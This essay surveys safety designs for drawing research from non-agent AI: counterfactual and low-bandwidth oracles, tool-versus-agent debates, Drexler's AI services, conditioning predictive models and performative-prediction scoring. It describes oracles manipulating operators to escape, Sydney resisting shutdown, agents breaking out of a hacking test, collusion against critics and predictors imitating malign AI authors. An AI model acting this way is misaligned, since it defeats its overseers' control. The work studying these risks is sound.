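Karnofsky distinguished his tools from oracles, which he took to be systems that have their own goals and that people either keep in a box or carefully design to be helpful. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. Even a perfect box lets the answers out, and a capable oracle could use them to bribe or blackmail its operators, feign benevolence, or subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release.

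In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give an output that gets it released, so they propose two designs that would not.

With their counterfactual oracle, the operators occasionally hide the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the facts and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, switch it off, and only then read what it wrote. In symbols:

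reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², meaning its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating people doesn't increase the reward, because they see the answer only when the reward is fixed at zero.

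Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If a prediction was public, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, so publishing a prediction of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, as the design intends. An oracle optimized for accurate public predictions would have answered 10.5 for that company, because publishing that figure would have raised its profit to 10.5.

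The oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody got an answer, which is sometimes what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that stop being true once people act on them. The design is awkward for other uses. The oracle learns only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so if operators erase one answer in a hundred, 500 training examples take about 50,000 questions. During an erasure, operators can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on what people do after reading the second's. An automatic system also has to be able to judge the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is pointless unless somebody will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes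 a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system plans with, so operators don't lose real answers.

The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its operators consider safe, which in the extreme case is just "yes" and "no". The oracle still has an incentive to escape but no longer has the means. Because people always read the answer, the design suits questions whose best answer stays the same when people know it. The reward must also depend on one answer at a time, or the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. Operators can get half the answer from each of two oracles, but only if they can check and reward the first half before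 asking for the second.

A low-bandwidth oracle could still be of some use to safety research. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving it a list of research projects and asking which is most likely to succeed. The funder pays for the recommended project and another picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better the recommended one did, by whatever standard people choose. But scoring the answer takes years, and people still have to think of the projects and do the work.

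The counterfactual oracle can give long answers, so it could produce a mathematical proof that a program can check. It can't usefully design an alignment method whose flaws appear only in use, because no automatic judge could score the design. Both oracles also require developers to build a system that values only the intended reward for the current question. Nobody can reliably train a neural network to do this, so for now the designs mainly show which questions would be safe to ask if someone could.

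### Two arguments that tools become agents

Armstrong has also argued, in the forum post *Tools want to become agents*, that a tool's best plan will often involve making the tool an agent. Suppose someone asks a powerful planner how to reach a goal with the resources available. The planner is itself one of those resources, and may be the most effective. So for almost any goal, a very good plan is to turn the planner into an agent with that goal. A plan could also do this less explicitly, by making the planner an agent only after many steps, or by getting people to consult it constantly and always follow its advice.

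In the discussion below the post, one objector compared this to asking Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells and getting a route to Timbuktu. The objector argued that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that stopping doesn't prevent the suggested plan from creating an agent. He is right, but a map program will never suggest such a plan, because it searches only through routes. His argument applies to planners that can consider anything, including changes to themselves. He also concludes that the tool would be motivated to have people turn it into an agent, but this doesn't follow, because a plan can score highly without the planner having any motive to see it adopted. People could still read the plan and refuse it. Armstrong accepted that he could build a toy example in which a tool's best plan is to become an agent, and that the real question was how far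 it generalises.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. The first is commercial. As an AI gets better, its owner gains more by removing the human who supervises it. Suppose a trading program and its human supervisor each take 50 milliseconds per decision, for a total of 100. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total to 55 milliseconds, and removing the person as well cuts it to 5. If the person stays, a faster program can never more than double the overall speed.

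People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. People who rely on a tool check it less and lose the skill to check it, so a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Gwern adds that customers don't really want advice, since someone looking up directions would usually prefer just to be at the destination.

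Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their data, computations and experiments. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen examples to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line, but only about ten if it can choose each one, because it can ask about the middle, discard half the line and repeat. Gwern finds similar choices throughout machine learning, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and what network design to use. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and superhuman level by playing against itself. He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful can do at least as well as any tool, since it can always choose to only communicate.

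Gwern's evidence is uneven, because he counts very different things as agency. A network that gives some words in a sentence more weight than others isn't aimed at changing anything outside itself. Karnofsky could still count it as a tool, along with a program that plays Go against itself on an isolated computer. Gwern's argument is stronger when learning requires experiments in the real world. His proof concerns the best an agent could do and leaves out training costs and safety.

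Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied to Gwern when GPT-3.5 was a current model. He didn't dispute that agents would be useful or that people would build them, but he argued that most of the intelligence would come from prediction on static data, which he considered hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He compared GPT-3.5 to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift was the next-word predictor, which took 99.9% of the computing power used to build the model, and the adapter was the small amount of further training that made it a useful chatbot.

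If Barak is right, developers already make a very capable predictor before they train it to act, and they could stop there. But someone who got hold of the predictor might be able to add the adapter with little computing power. Gwern became more worried after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, but a lot of text is about people pursuing goals.

### From chatbots to agents

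The language models of 2020 to 2023 seemed to support Karnofsky's position, because GPT-3 and, at first, ChatGPT only returned text. In April 2023, West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* how well the two sides' predictions had held up. JP Addison answered that both had been fairly wrong. He said that single systems were useful for far more than the tool camp had expected, but were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had thought so much general ability would require agency. Others disagreed about how passive the models were. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

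Those models were also better at understanding ordinary requests than some safety researchers had expected. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of West's question recalled a standard thought experiment in which an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the room, because more water makes success slightly more certain. By 2023 it was easy to imagine a robot with a language model that would fill the cauldron and stop when told to. This is evidence against the idea that any capable system will take instructions disastrously literally, but it is little evidence about whether the system will behave well when it could gain by misbehaving.

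Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest prediction in West's discussion, that the industry would build agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. He would count himself very wrong if, five years later, nobody had coordinated to hold agents back and the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people. Three and a half years after his prediction, the best models can complete many software tasks that take a skilled person hours, so the prediction has already proved correct by his own standard.

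Commercial demand seems to have driven the change, as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects company announcements about agents. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to agents, xAI promoted Grok 3 as the start of an age of "reasoning agents", and Google announced agents that could learn a task from a single demonstration. By 2026, the AI companies themselves were using agents every day.

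There is no sign that it happened the way Armstrong described. Companies built agents openly because agents sell, and they didn't need a clever plan from a tool to persuade them. One commenter on *Tools want to become agents* had asked how to stop people from repeatedly giving a tool slightly more agency when each step looks sensible at the time. That turned out to be the more practical worry. Companies added web search, then permission to run code, then permission to work unsupervised for an hour, and each addition was useful.

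In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test of their hacking ability. This and other incidents prompted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to ask, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), what causes such behaviour.

Bengio traces this behaviour to training. A model first learns to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for giving correct answers, pleasing human raters, and completing tasks that involve software tools or other people. After training, the model acts as if the rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at reaching goals may pursue these too, even though nobody asked it to. Bengio presents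 these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, such behaviour could get more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

Bengio's account suggests that Karnofsky drew the line between tools and agents in the wrong place. A chatbot that only displays text counts as a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but its developers may have trained it to get correct answers and please raters. Raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear over text that is true, so the chatbot learns to flatter. Yudkowsky feared a similar problem, in which outputs are selected for their effect on the reader. Here the selection happens during training, so nobody has to program a search for such outputs. Removing the chatbot's access to tools would limit the damage it could do but wouldn't stop the flattery.

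Events have supported Barak's view more than the rise of agents might suggest. Bengio agrees that models get most of their data about the world from the initial imitation training, so much of a model's ability still comes from the static predictor. But Barak's 99.9% figure describes a model built before companies trained heavily for reasoning and action, and even a small amount of further training can change what a model does with its knowledge.

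Karnofsky was right that general AI could first arrive as a system that mostly answers questions, but he was mistaken if he expected companies to leave it that way. A laboratory can still choose to use such a system for safety research. Gwern's commercial argument is weaker for this work than for trading, because researchers have to check the results anyway and gain little by taking themselves out of the process. The laboratory would have to limit how it trains the system as well as what the system can do. This is the idea behind Bengio's proposal for a predictor with no preference among outcomes.

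## AI services: Drexler's plan to automate research without a general agent

Another way to get research out of capable AI is to divide the work among many systems, none of which has to be an agent with far-reaching goals. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest version of this idea. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls the result comprehensive AI services. A service is a task, such as translating a document or designing a computer chip, that a system performs for a person or another program. If the services together cover everything people want done, including the development of new services, they amount to general AI, even though no single system does it all.

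### Research as a set of bounded tasks

I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine. Drexler accepts that AI can improve AI in a feedback loop, but sees no reason for the loop to run inside one machine. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those people still do in AI research. This research already consists of separate jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and comparing network designs, none of which requires competence in everything. By 2017, programs were searching for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define the range of options.

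Each service has a fixed job, limited resources and a definite end. A translation system, for example, takes in text, returns a translation and stops. It could know a great deal about chemistry or history, because that would improve its translations, and still do nothing except translate. Drexler thinks that strong optimisation makes such limits tighter. If developers reward a system for doing its task well with little computation, training tends to remove computation spent on anything else, including planning for world domination.

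The argument is convincing for translation but much less so for a job like running a company's computers for a month, where planning ahead, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown might all help get the work done efficiently. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation.

### One pipeline, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to halve the computing power that speech recognition on phones needs. The steps below adapt Drexler's account of engineering design to this case, and the numbers are illustrative.

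| Step | Input | Output | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specify | The request, and people's answers to follow-up questions | A target: at most 5% errors at half the computing power | When people accept the target |
| Propose | The target and a library of known methods | 100 network designs | After the hundredth design |
| Train | The designs and a fixed set of recordings | 100 trained models | After 10 chip-hours per design |
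| Test | The models and a new set of recordings | Error rates and the five best models | After one pass |
| Criticise | The five models and their results | A list of faults, such as frequent errors on children's voices | After one day |
| Decide | The results and the list of faults | People approve a model, reject all five or change the target | When they have decided |

A different service criticises the proposals, and the laboratory rewards it for finding faults. Ordinary code passes the results along. The proposer's reward doesn't depend on how many phones eventually use its design, and the trainer has no further task once its chip-hours run out.

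The pipeline's discoveries can still speed up later research, although no service rewrites itself. Suppose one of the designs includes a training method that needs a third less computing power. The laboratory adds it to the library, and in the next round the trainer can try 150 designs with the computing power previously needed for 100, which improves the chances of finding another such method.

Drexler also responds to the worry that competition will push people out of the process. People slow research down when they take part in each round, but they can set its goals or monitor its results from outside the loop. He thinks basic research on algorithms needs few people inside the loop, because a new algorithm doesn't directly affect the world until someone builds an application with it. Developing applications requires people anyway, to say what they want.

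This leaves the monitors with a hard job. A fast loop would give them a lot to inspect, and Drexler doesn't discuss what kinds of misbehaviour they should look for or how they should intervene. His plan also doesn't slow AI down, though if it works, it makes a fast takeoff less dangerous. He sees no obvious limit to how fast automated research could go, and he expects familiar harms, such as misuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than most people think.

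### Developing a system and running it

Drexler points out that competence doesn't require continued learning, even in people, who normally learn while they work. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from performing a task. A self-driving car runs a fixed version of its program, while the manufacturer collects driving data from all its cars, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it out as an update. If 10,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, the manufacturer gains 500,000 kilometres of experience daily, compared with 50 for a car that learned alone.

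The main safety benefit is that customers run the same system the developer tested. A system that keeps modifying itself could pass a test and later behave differently. The finished product also doesn't need the tools for developing AI, so a translation service can't build a better translator.

In an earlier proposal, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler wanted to restrict knowledge as well. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how far something can be compressed. Developers would have a capable AI produce the smallest system that could still learn anything, which would remove vocabulary, facts about the world and any plans for acting in it. They would then train each copy of this learner in one subject. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft could excel at aerodynamics without having any information about politics. Restarting it from a saved copy before each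 task would stop it from accumulating information. By 2019 he still considered such restrictions useful, but he relied more on limiting tasks, because jobs like translation need broad knowledge.

### Predicting approval

A bounded service can still produce a terrible plan. Drexler discusses an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. In his version, many services propose and assess experiments, and a separate predictor estimates whether people would approve of each one. Developers would train the predictor on news, history, law, fiction and advice columns, which show how people react to what others do. They would also hold contests in which people try to fool it. If its output indicates that people would care about a plan but leaves their approval uncertain, the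 system consults a person.

The predictor can reject a plan that openly includes kidnapping, but it can't reject a drug trial over a side effect that nobody foresaw, because predicting how people would react to an event is different from predicting the event. If developers reward the planner for getting plans past the predictor, the planner may also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

Developers later built approval predictors, but they have mostly used them to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, a possibility Drexler had noted. Training a system this way can produce the kind of flattery that Bengio traces to training on human ratings, and the predictor loses much of the independence that made a separate judge attractive.

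Drexler suggests scoring services that give advice by what would happen if the client followed the advice, rather than by actual results. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it and plan B is worth 8, but she has a 50% chance of following A and a 90% chance of following B. If developers score the adviser by actual results, its expected score is 5 for A and 7.2 for B, so it recommends the worse plan. It can also raise its score by manipulating her into accepting its advice. Under Drexler's scoring, A gets 10 and B gets 8, so the adviser recommends A and gains nothing by persuading her to accept it.

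This removes one of the incentives behind Yudkowsky's worry about explanations, if developers can train a system on the second score. To do so, they would have to estimate the results of following advice that clients often reject. Drexler admits that the market may prefer manipulative advisers anyway, because companies measure success by demand.

### When the parts add up to an agent

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but questions many of his conclusions. One reason for doubt is that a set of harmless services can behave like an agent. For example, a loop of ordinary code could be instructed to increase a company's profit. It would call one service to make a plan, another to write the messages and a third to measure the results, then save everything in a database and start again. The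 loop could pursue profit for years even though each service finishes its task within minutes.

Drexler replies, correctly, that a group of agents need not act as one agent. For example, three services that vote on options can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent agent would. But a group still might act as one agent, particularly if someone has given it a common objective. Drexler accepts that there is no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he had already warned in 2015 that people could build risky systems from safe components. He considers people who deliberately build money-maximisers an especially difficult problem.

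His better reply is that a system made of separate parts is easier to control than a single opaque one. Engineers can read the messages between services, cut a connection or replace a component. They can also add critics. If each of ten independent critics has a 50% chance of noticing a deceptive proposal, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. Drexler argues that deceptive services would find it hard to collude with critics that have different training, different information, opposing objectives and no memory of earlier rounds, since one honest critic could expose the rest.

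The 0.1% figure holds only if the critics' errors are independent. Ten copies of a critic with the same blind spot are no better than one. More capable services make this problem worse, because a single service that can deceive all its critics is a serious danger however well the engineers arranged the rest.

### Why anyone would build the agent anyway

Drexler thinks the incentives to build a general, self-modifying agent are weak, since services could do anything useful that it could do. He grants that the need for speed favours automatic control in missile defence and financial trading. For strategy, he argues, the quality of decisions matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Letting people choose needn't slow the response much either. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the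 strategy allows for an immediate response.

This underestimates how much people will pay for convenience. A product that chooses the services, connects them and deals with failures is worth more to customers than the separate parts. Gwern had made a similar commercial case for agents three years earlier. Some buyers also have a worse motive, which is to gain a decisive lead over their rivals. If a general agent could provide that lead before rivals had prepared defences, building it quickly would be very valuable to these buyers.

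Drexler hopes the defences will come first, because highly capable services for security and monitoring would exist before the agents did. But he also expects those services to make such agents easier to build, and he concludes that people will probably build them "unless actively prevented". His plan therefore still needs rules or some other restraint on competitors, though it may give people more time and useful tools to put that restraint in place.

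### The forecast and the practice of 2025 and 2026

Drexler offered the services model both as a forecast of how AI would develop and as advice. If companies developed AI differently, that is evidence against the forecast, but the advice might still be good.

Drexler was right that research automation would come piece by piece, through tools that researchers use, and that people would move from technical work towards describing tasks and judging results. Anthropic's move from chatbots to coding agents fits this description, and happened without a machine that rewrites itself in isolation. The weights of today's commercial agents also stay fixed between releases, so these agents are not the self-modifying kind that Drexler thought pointless.

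He was wrong about generality. Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would even mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge, and he thought it would be surprising if a single type of network were the best at Go, face recognition and translation. His report cites the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's leading language models. The same model now translates, writes programs, interprets images and discusses law. Specialised systems remain important in areas such as protein structure, but companies mostly build new services by giving a general model new instructions. (Whether a specialist can match a general model is a separate question, and later experiments address it.)

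These products still use Drexler's division of labour. Developers often split a large job among many instances of a general model, with one planning, several searching or writing code and another reviewing. Each instance gets a task and a limited budget, returns its result and stops. This closely resembles the speech-recognition pipeline above, except that the same model may do every step.

That exception matters for safety because the instance that reviews code is also capable of persuading people and breaking into computers. If it shares its weights with the instance that wrote the code, it probably also shares many of the same blind spots. Instructions and permissions in the scaffold keep it in its role. An operator can change those in a minute, whereas giving a narrow specialist new abilities would take further training.

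The tasks have also grown longer, to at least 16 hours of skilled work by METR's measure. A task of that length still has an end, but it leaves much more room for planning than a translation does. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which is about as bounded as a task can be, yet this didn't limit the means they used. This is strong evidence against relying on a definite end point to keep a capable system safe. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's full design, in which separate services would have had to propose, criticise and approve each step.

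A laboratory that wants those safeguards now has to add them deliberately. It can give each instance only the files it needs, erase the instance's memory after every task, and use another company's model as the critic. Using another company's model is cheap, but leading models are trained on much of the same text, so the laboratory would have to measure how often they make the same mistakes before treating them as independent.

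## Conditioning predictive models: asking a predictor for safety research

Drexler hoped to use AI for research by dividing the work into small tasks. With a good enough predictor, a laboratory might not need to divide the work, because it could have the model predict the finished research. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They assume that a language model is a predictor of the world, with no aims of its own, and look for safe ways to use it even if nobody can read its internal knowledge. Their main example is having the model predict the work of human alignment researchers in circumstances more favourable than the real ones.

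### A camera pointed at the internet

The idea starts from a thought experiment in an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others. A camera films a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show tomorrow. If it predicts an image of the diamond, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens. The model would predict the same image in both cases because it predicts what the camera will show, not where the diamond will be.

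For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure that produced its training text. Things happen, people write about some of them, part of what they write ends up on the internet, and developers download it, filter it and cut it into fragments of words. A model that predicts this text well needs some representation of what lies behind it, such as the writer, her circumstances and the events she describes. These are hidden states, which the model has to infer from the text. If h is one possible state of the world, then:

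P(new text | prompt) = sum over all h of P(new text | h, prompt) × P(h | prompt)

A prompt raises the probability of the states that would have led to it, and the continuation is what those states would produce next. The inference also works backwards in time, so if someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is almost certainly there today.

People can therefore condition the model only on observations, not on facts. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. For example, people can't make the model assume that an alignment method works. They can only give it a text in which respected researchers say so. The model then has to account for all the ways such a text could have come about, and its conclusion depends on what else it has learned. If the prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about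 him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one that had learned he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen et al., 2022) describes how researchers might prompt a predictive model to produce alignment research. They write press statements, news articles and papers from an imaginary world where everybody has agreed to work on alignment. They put these in the prompt, followed by the title of a new paper, such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". To continue the text well, the model has to predict what a global research effort would have found in ten years. The researchers can then use the results without waiting ten years.

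Hubinger and colleagues tried a much simpler version with GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, a fair prediction of what an article with that title would say. When they presented the article as a technical report from ARC, Christiano's research organisation, the model wrote text that was at least presented as a full solution. The new prompt changed who the likely author was, but the result didn't show whether the text was the model's best attempt or only an imitation of a more confident report.

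A model may also fail to predict the future at all. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were the present even when the prompt specified a later date. A related model often rated newspaper articles as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It was also inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that people can ask for text from a specific website in a specific future year. Developers could also train the model on text in chronological order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text.

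### When the likeliest author is an AI

In 1990, someone who found a record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have assumed that two great human players had played it. By 2022, the most likely explanation was that a computer had played it. Similarly, as AI improves, a brilliant paper can become stronger evidence that an AI wrote it. GPT-3.5 once ended an article about the future of AI by attributing the article to an AI writer.

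Asking a predictor for safety research is dangerous if the predicted author is a malign AI, meaning one with harmful goals that would write a paper to manipulate its readers. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers condition the model on a brilliant safety paper from some future year, and that the probability of such a paper appearing is 0.5 if a malign AI is writing papers by then and 0.01 if people are writing them. The model's prediction also depends on its prior, the probability it gives to a malign AI existing by that date before taking the paper into account.

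| Prior for a malign AI | Malign AI and paper | People and paper | Probability that the AI is the author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 | about 96% |
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | about 34% |

With a prior of 30%, a perfectly accurate predictor would write the paper as the malign AI would in about 96 of every 100 attempts, even though the predictor has no harmful goal and has done what people asked.

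To imitate a malign AI, the model only needs enough information to predict that such an AI might exist and what it might try to do, as people can. It doesn't need to be superintelligent or to have seen any text by a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who does his best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting him would be foolish, even though he has only human ability. For planning purposes, they assume that reading such an output is always fatal. That seems too pessimistic for a weak predictor, which might not imitate a cunning author well. But a model that can write a brilliant safety paper is probably also good at writing one with a hidden flaw.

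Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AI is unlikely to arise, but dangerous if it is likely. So unless people can make malign AI less likely, conditioning works mainly in worlds that would have been all right without it.

### Making a human author more likely

One way to change the odds is to lower the prior by conditioning on events that hold AI back, such as an earthquake that destroys chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that ends AI development but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. Predicting a war harms no one, and the predicted survivors' research could still be useful in the real world.

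The requested events can't be too improbable, because the model may give some probability to a malign AI that already exists and could fake the evidence of the war. Suppose that probability is 1%, and the requested events also have a 1% chance of happening naturally. A hidden AI that could stage whatever people ask for would do so with probability close to 1, so the two explanations are about equally likely. If the events were any less probable, the hidden AI would be the more likely explanation. Training only on text from before advanced AI would allow less probable requests, but it would leave the model with much less data and rule out many useful questions.

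Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. But any AI-written text that gets through would push the model away from learning this rule. A malign AI, if one existed, could also get people to write text that serves its goals. Alternatively, developers could accept that there may be AI authors but condition on a world in which laboratories use the best available alignment methods. This requires researchers to already have a good idea of which methods those are.

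Users could also split a project into many short predictions, because a malign AI is less likely to appear within a few months than within ten years. But if each prediction independently has a 2% chance of coming from such an AI, they should expect one bad result in every 50. They also can't simply give one answer to the next set of predicted researchers as a starting point. A year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each such step makes it more probable that an AI wrote it.

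The most practical advice may be to ask for less. If people have a 0.2 chance of writing a more ordinary paper and the other numbers stay the same, a 1% prior on an AI author gives a posterior of only about 2.5%, though a 30% prior still gives 52%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that researchers list prompts describing increasingly unlikely results, test the answers to each, and stop once the answers no longer improve. Asking for more than the model can do adds risk without improving the research.

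Careful prompts might extend the safe range from what a typical person would write to what any conceivable group of people could produce. Hubinger and colleagues have in mind very capable people working under perfect conditions for perhaps five years. Only an AI could plausibly write anything beyond that. They hope conditioning could produce enough research to align the next generation of models, which would exceed this limit. Because of the limit, they don't offer conditioning as a permanent solution to alignment.

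### Three ways to fail

Lucassen and colleagues explain why researchers might use a predictor despite these dangers by separating three risks. Timeout risk is the chance that someone else builds a dangerous AI before researchers have a working alignment method. Downside risk is the chance that the researchers themselves cause a catastrophe, for example by carrying out a drastic plan that goes wrong. Simulation risk is the chance that the predictor predicts the output of a malign AI and the researchers read it. If nobody has yet used a predictor in this way, simulation risk is still tiny, so it may be worth accepting some of it to greatly reduce the other two.

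Predicted safety research might greatly reduce timeout risk, the risk that dangerous AI arrives before researchers solve alignment. Suppose researchers expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect dangerous AI in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates vary independently, alignment comes first only about 8% of the time. If predicted research saves ten years, the chance rises to 50%. Even if a malign author then ruined one in five of those successes, the chance of success would still be 40%.

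For a whole plan, let n be the model's probability that no malign AI exists, and let c be the chance that the plan would succeed in such a world. If people carry out the plan themselves, they succeed with probability c. If they ask the model for the results of a world in which the plan succeeded, a malign AI could stage that success with probability close to 1. The probability that the success is genuine is therefore:

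n × c / (n × c + 1 − n)

If n is 0.99 and c is 0.1, the formula gives about 91%, compared with a 10% chance in reality. If n is only 0.5, it gives about 9%, so attempting the plan directly is slightly better. In general, a prediction is better than a direct attempt if n is greater than 1/(2 − c). Predictions are therefore most valuable for plans that are unlikely to work, and in the period before the model assigns a substantial probability to malign AI.

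The 91% comes from very generous assumptions. Lucassen and colleagues suppose that the model is as competent as researchers need and that any genuine success solves the problem. A real model might predict a mediocre paper, or an impressive one with an honest mistake. The formula is also very sensitive to n, which nobody knows how to measure reliably.

Their model also implies that researchers can do better by asking the predictor for a whole plan than by doing the easy part themselves. Suppose the easy half of a plan has a 90% chance of success, the hard half has a 10% chance, and n is 0.99. If researchers ask for only the hard half and do the easy half themselves, they succeed about 82% of the time. If they ask for both halves at once, they succeed about 90% of the time. Adding the easy half to the request barely changes the odds of a malign author, because that half is so likely to succeed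 anyway, whereas doing it themselves carries a 10% chance of failure.

One reader of the proposal suggested choosing the request at random, so that a malign AI could not know which event to stage. Suppose there are four suitable events, each with a 1/8 chance of happening naturally. An AI that guesses which one people will ask for is right a quarter of the time, so the requested event is twice as likely with an AI as without one. If people predictably asked for one event, it would be eight times as likely. But someone replied that asking for "any one of the four" has the same effect as choosing at random, because the chance of one happening naturally is 1/2 and an AI can always stage one. It is therefore better to specify no more about the imaginary world than the research needs.

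### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can affect events once people have read it, even without a malign author. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a reference page, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because somebody makes it. It lists Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a company with a machine for predicting almost anything. The characters debate whether a machine that minimises its errors might learn to make such prophecies. Demski compares this to a prediction market, where people bet on future events and somebody who bets on a death would have a reason to cause it.

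Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of whether it will fail. If the forecast is 5%, they stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is 50%, so many withdraw their money that the bank fails half the time. Both forecasts are honest and exactly right once published. Now suppose developers reward the predictor with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is zero. The expected scores are:

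forecast of 5%: 0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20

forecast of 50%: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The predictor scores better by publishing 5%, which is also the better outcome for the bank. But if a forecast of 99% would cause a run that destroys the bank 99% of the time, the predictor's expected score for publishing it is about −0.06, which is better still. The score is higher when the outcome is more predictable, whether or not the outcome is good. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point when they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

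A predictor whose forecasts affect events may score better with an inaccurate forecast than with an accurate one. Suppose a new company's chance of survival is 10% plus 0.8 times the published forecast, because investors act on the forecast. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance it produces, and its expected logarithmic score is −0.69. A forecast of 90% produces an 82% chance of survival but scores better, at about −0.50. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honest forecasts have the best expected score when forecasts don't affect events), there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast doesn't match the outcome it produces.

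Training rewards this kind of steering only if people see the forecast before the outcome used to score it. A model trained on old text gets no such reward, because its predictions can't affect that text. But training also doesn't penalise the model for taking its influence into account, so it is unclear what it will do when people ask about a future that its answer could change.

Several scoring methods change the incentive itself. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scores that removes the reward for manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. The 2023 paper on honest predictions develops scores that can make the error in yes-or-no forecasts as small as desired. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses zero-sum competition, in which one predictor gains only what the other loses. A forecast that makes the future easier to predict helps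 both predictors, so neither gains an advantage. This works only if the predictors really compete, which is doubtful if they are copies of the same model.

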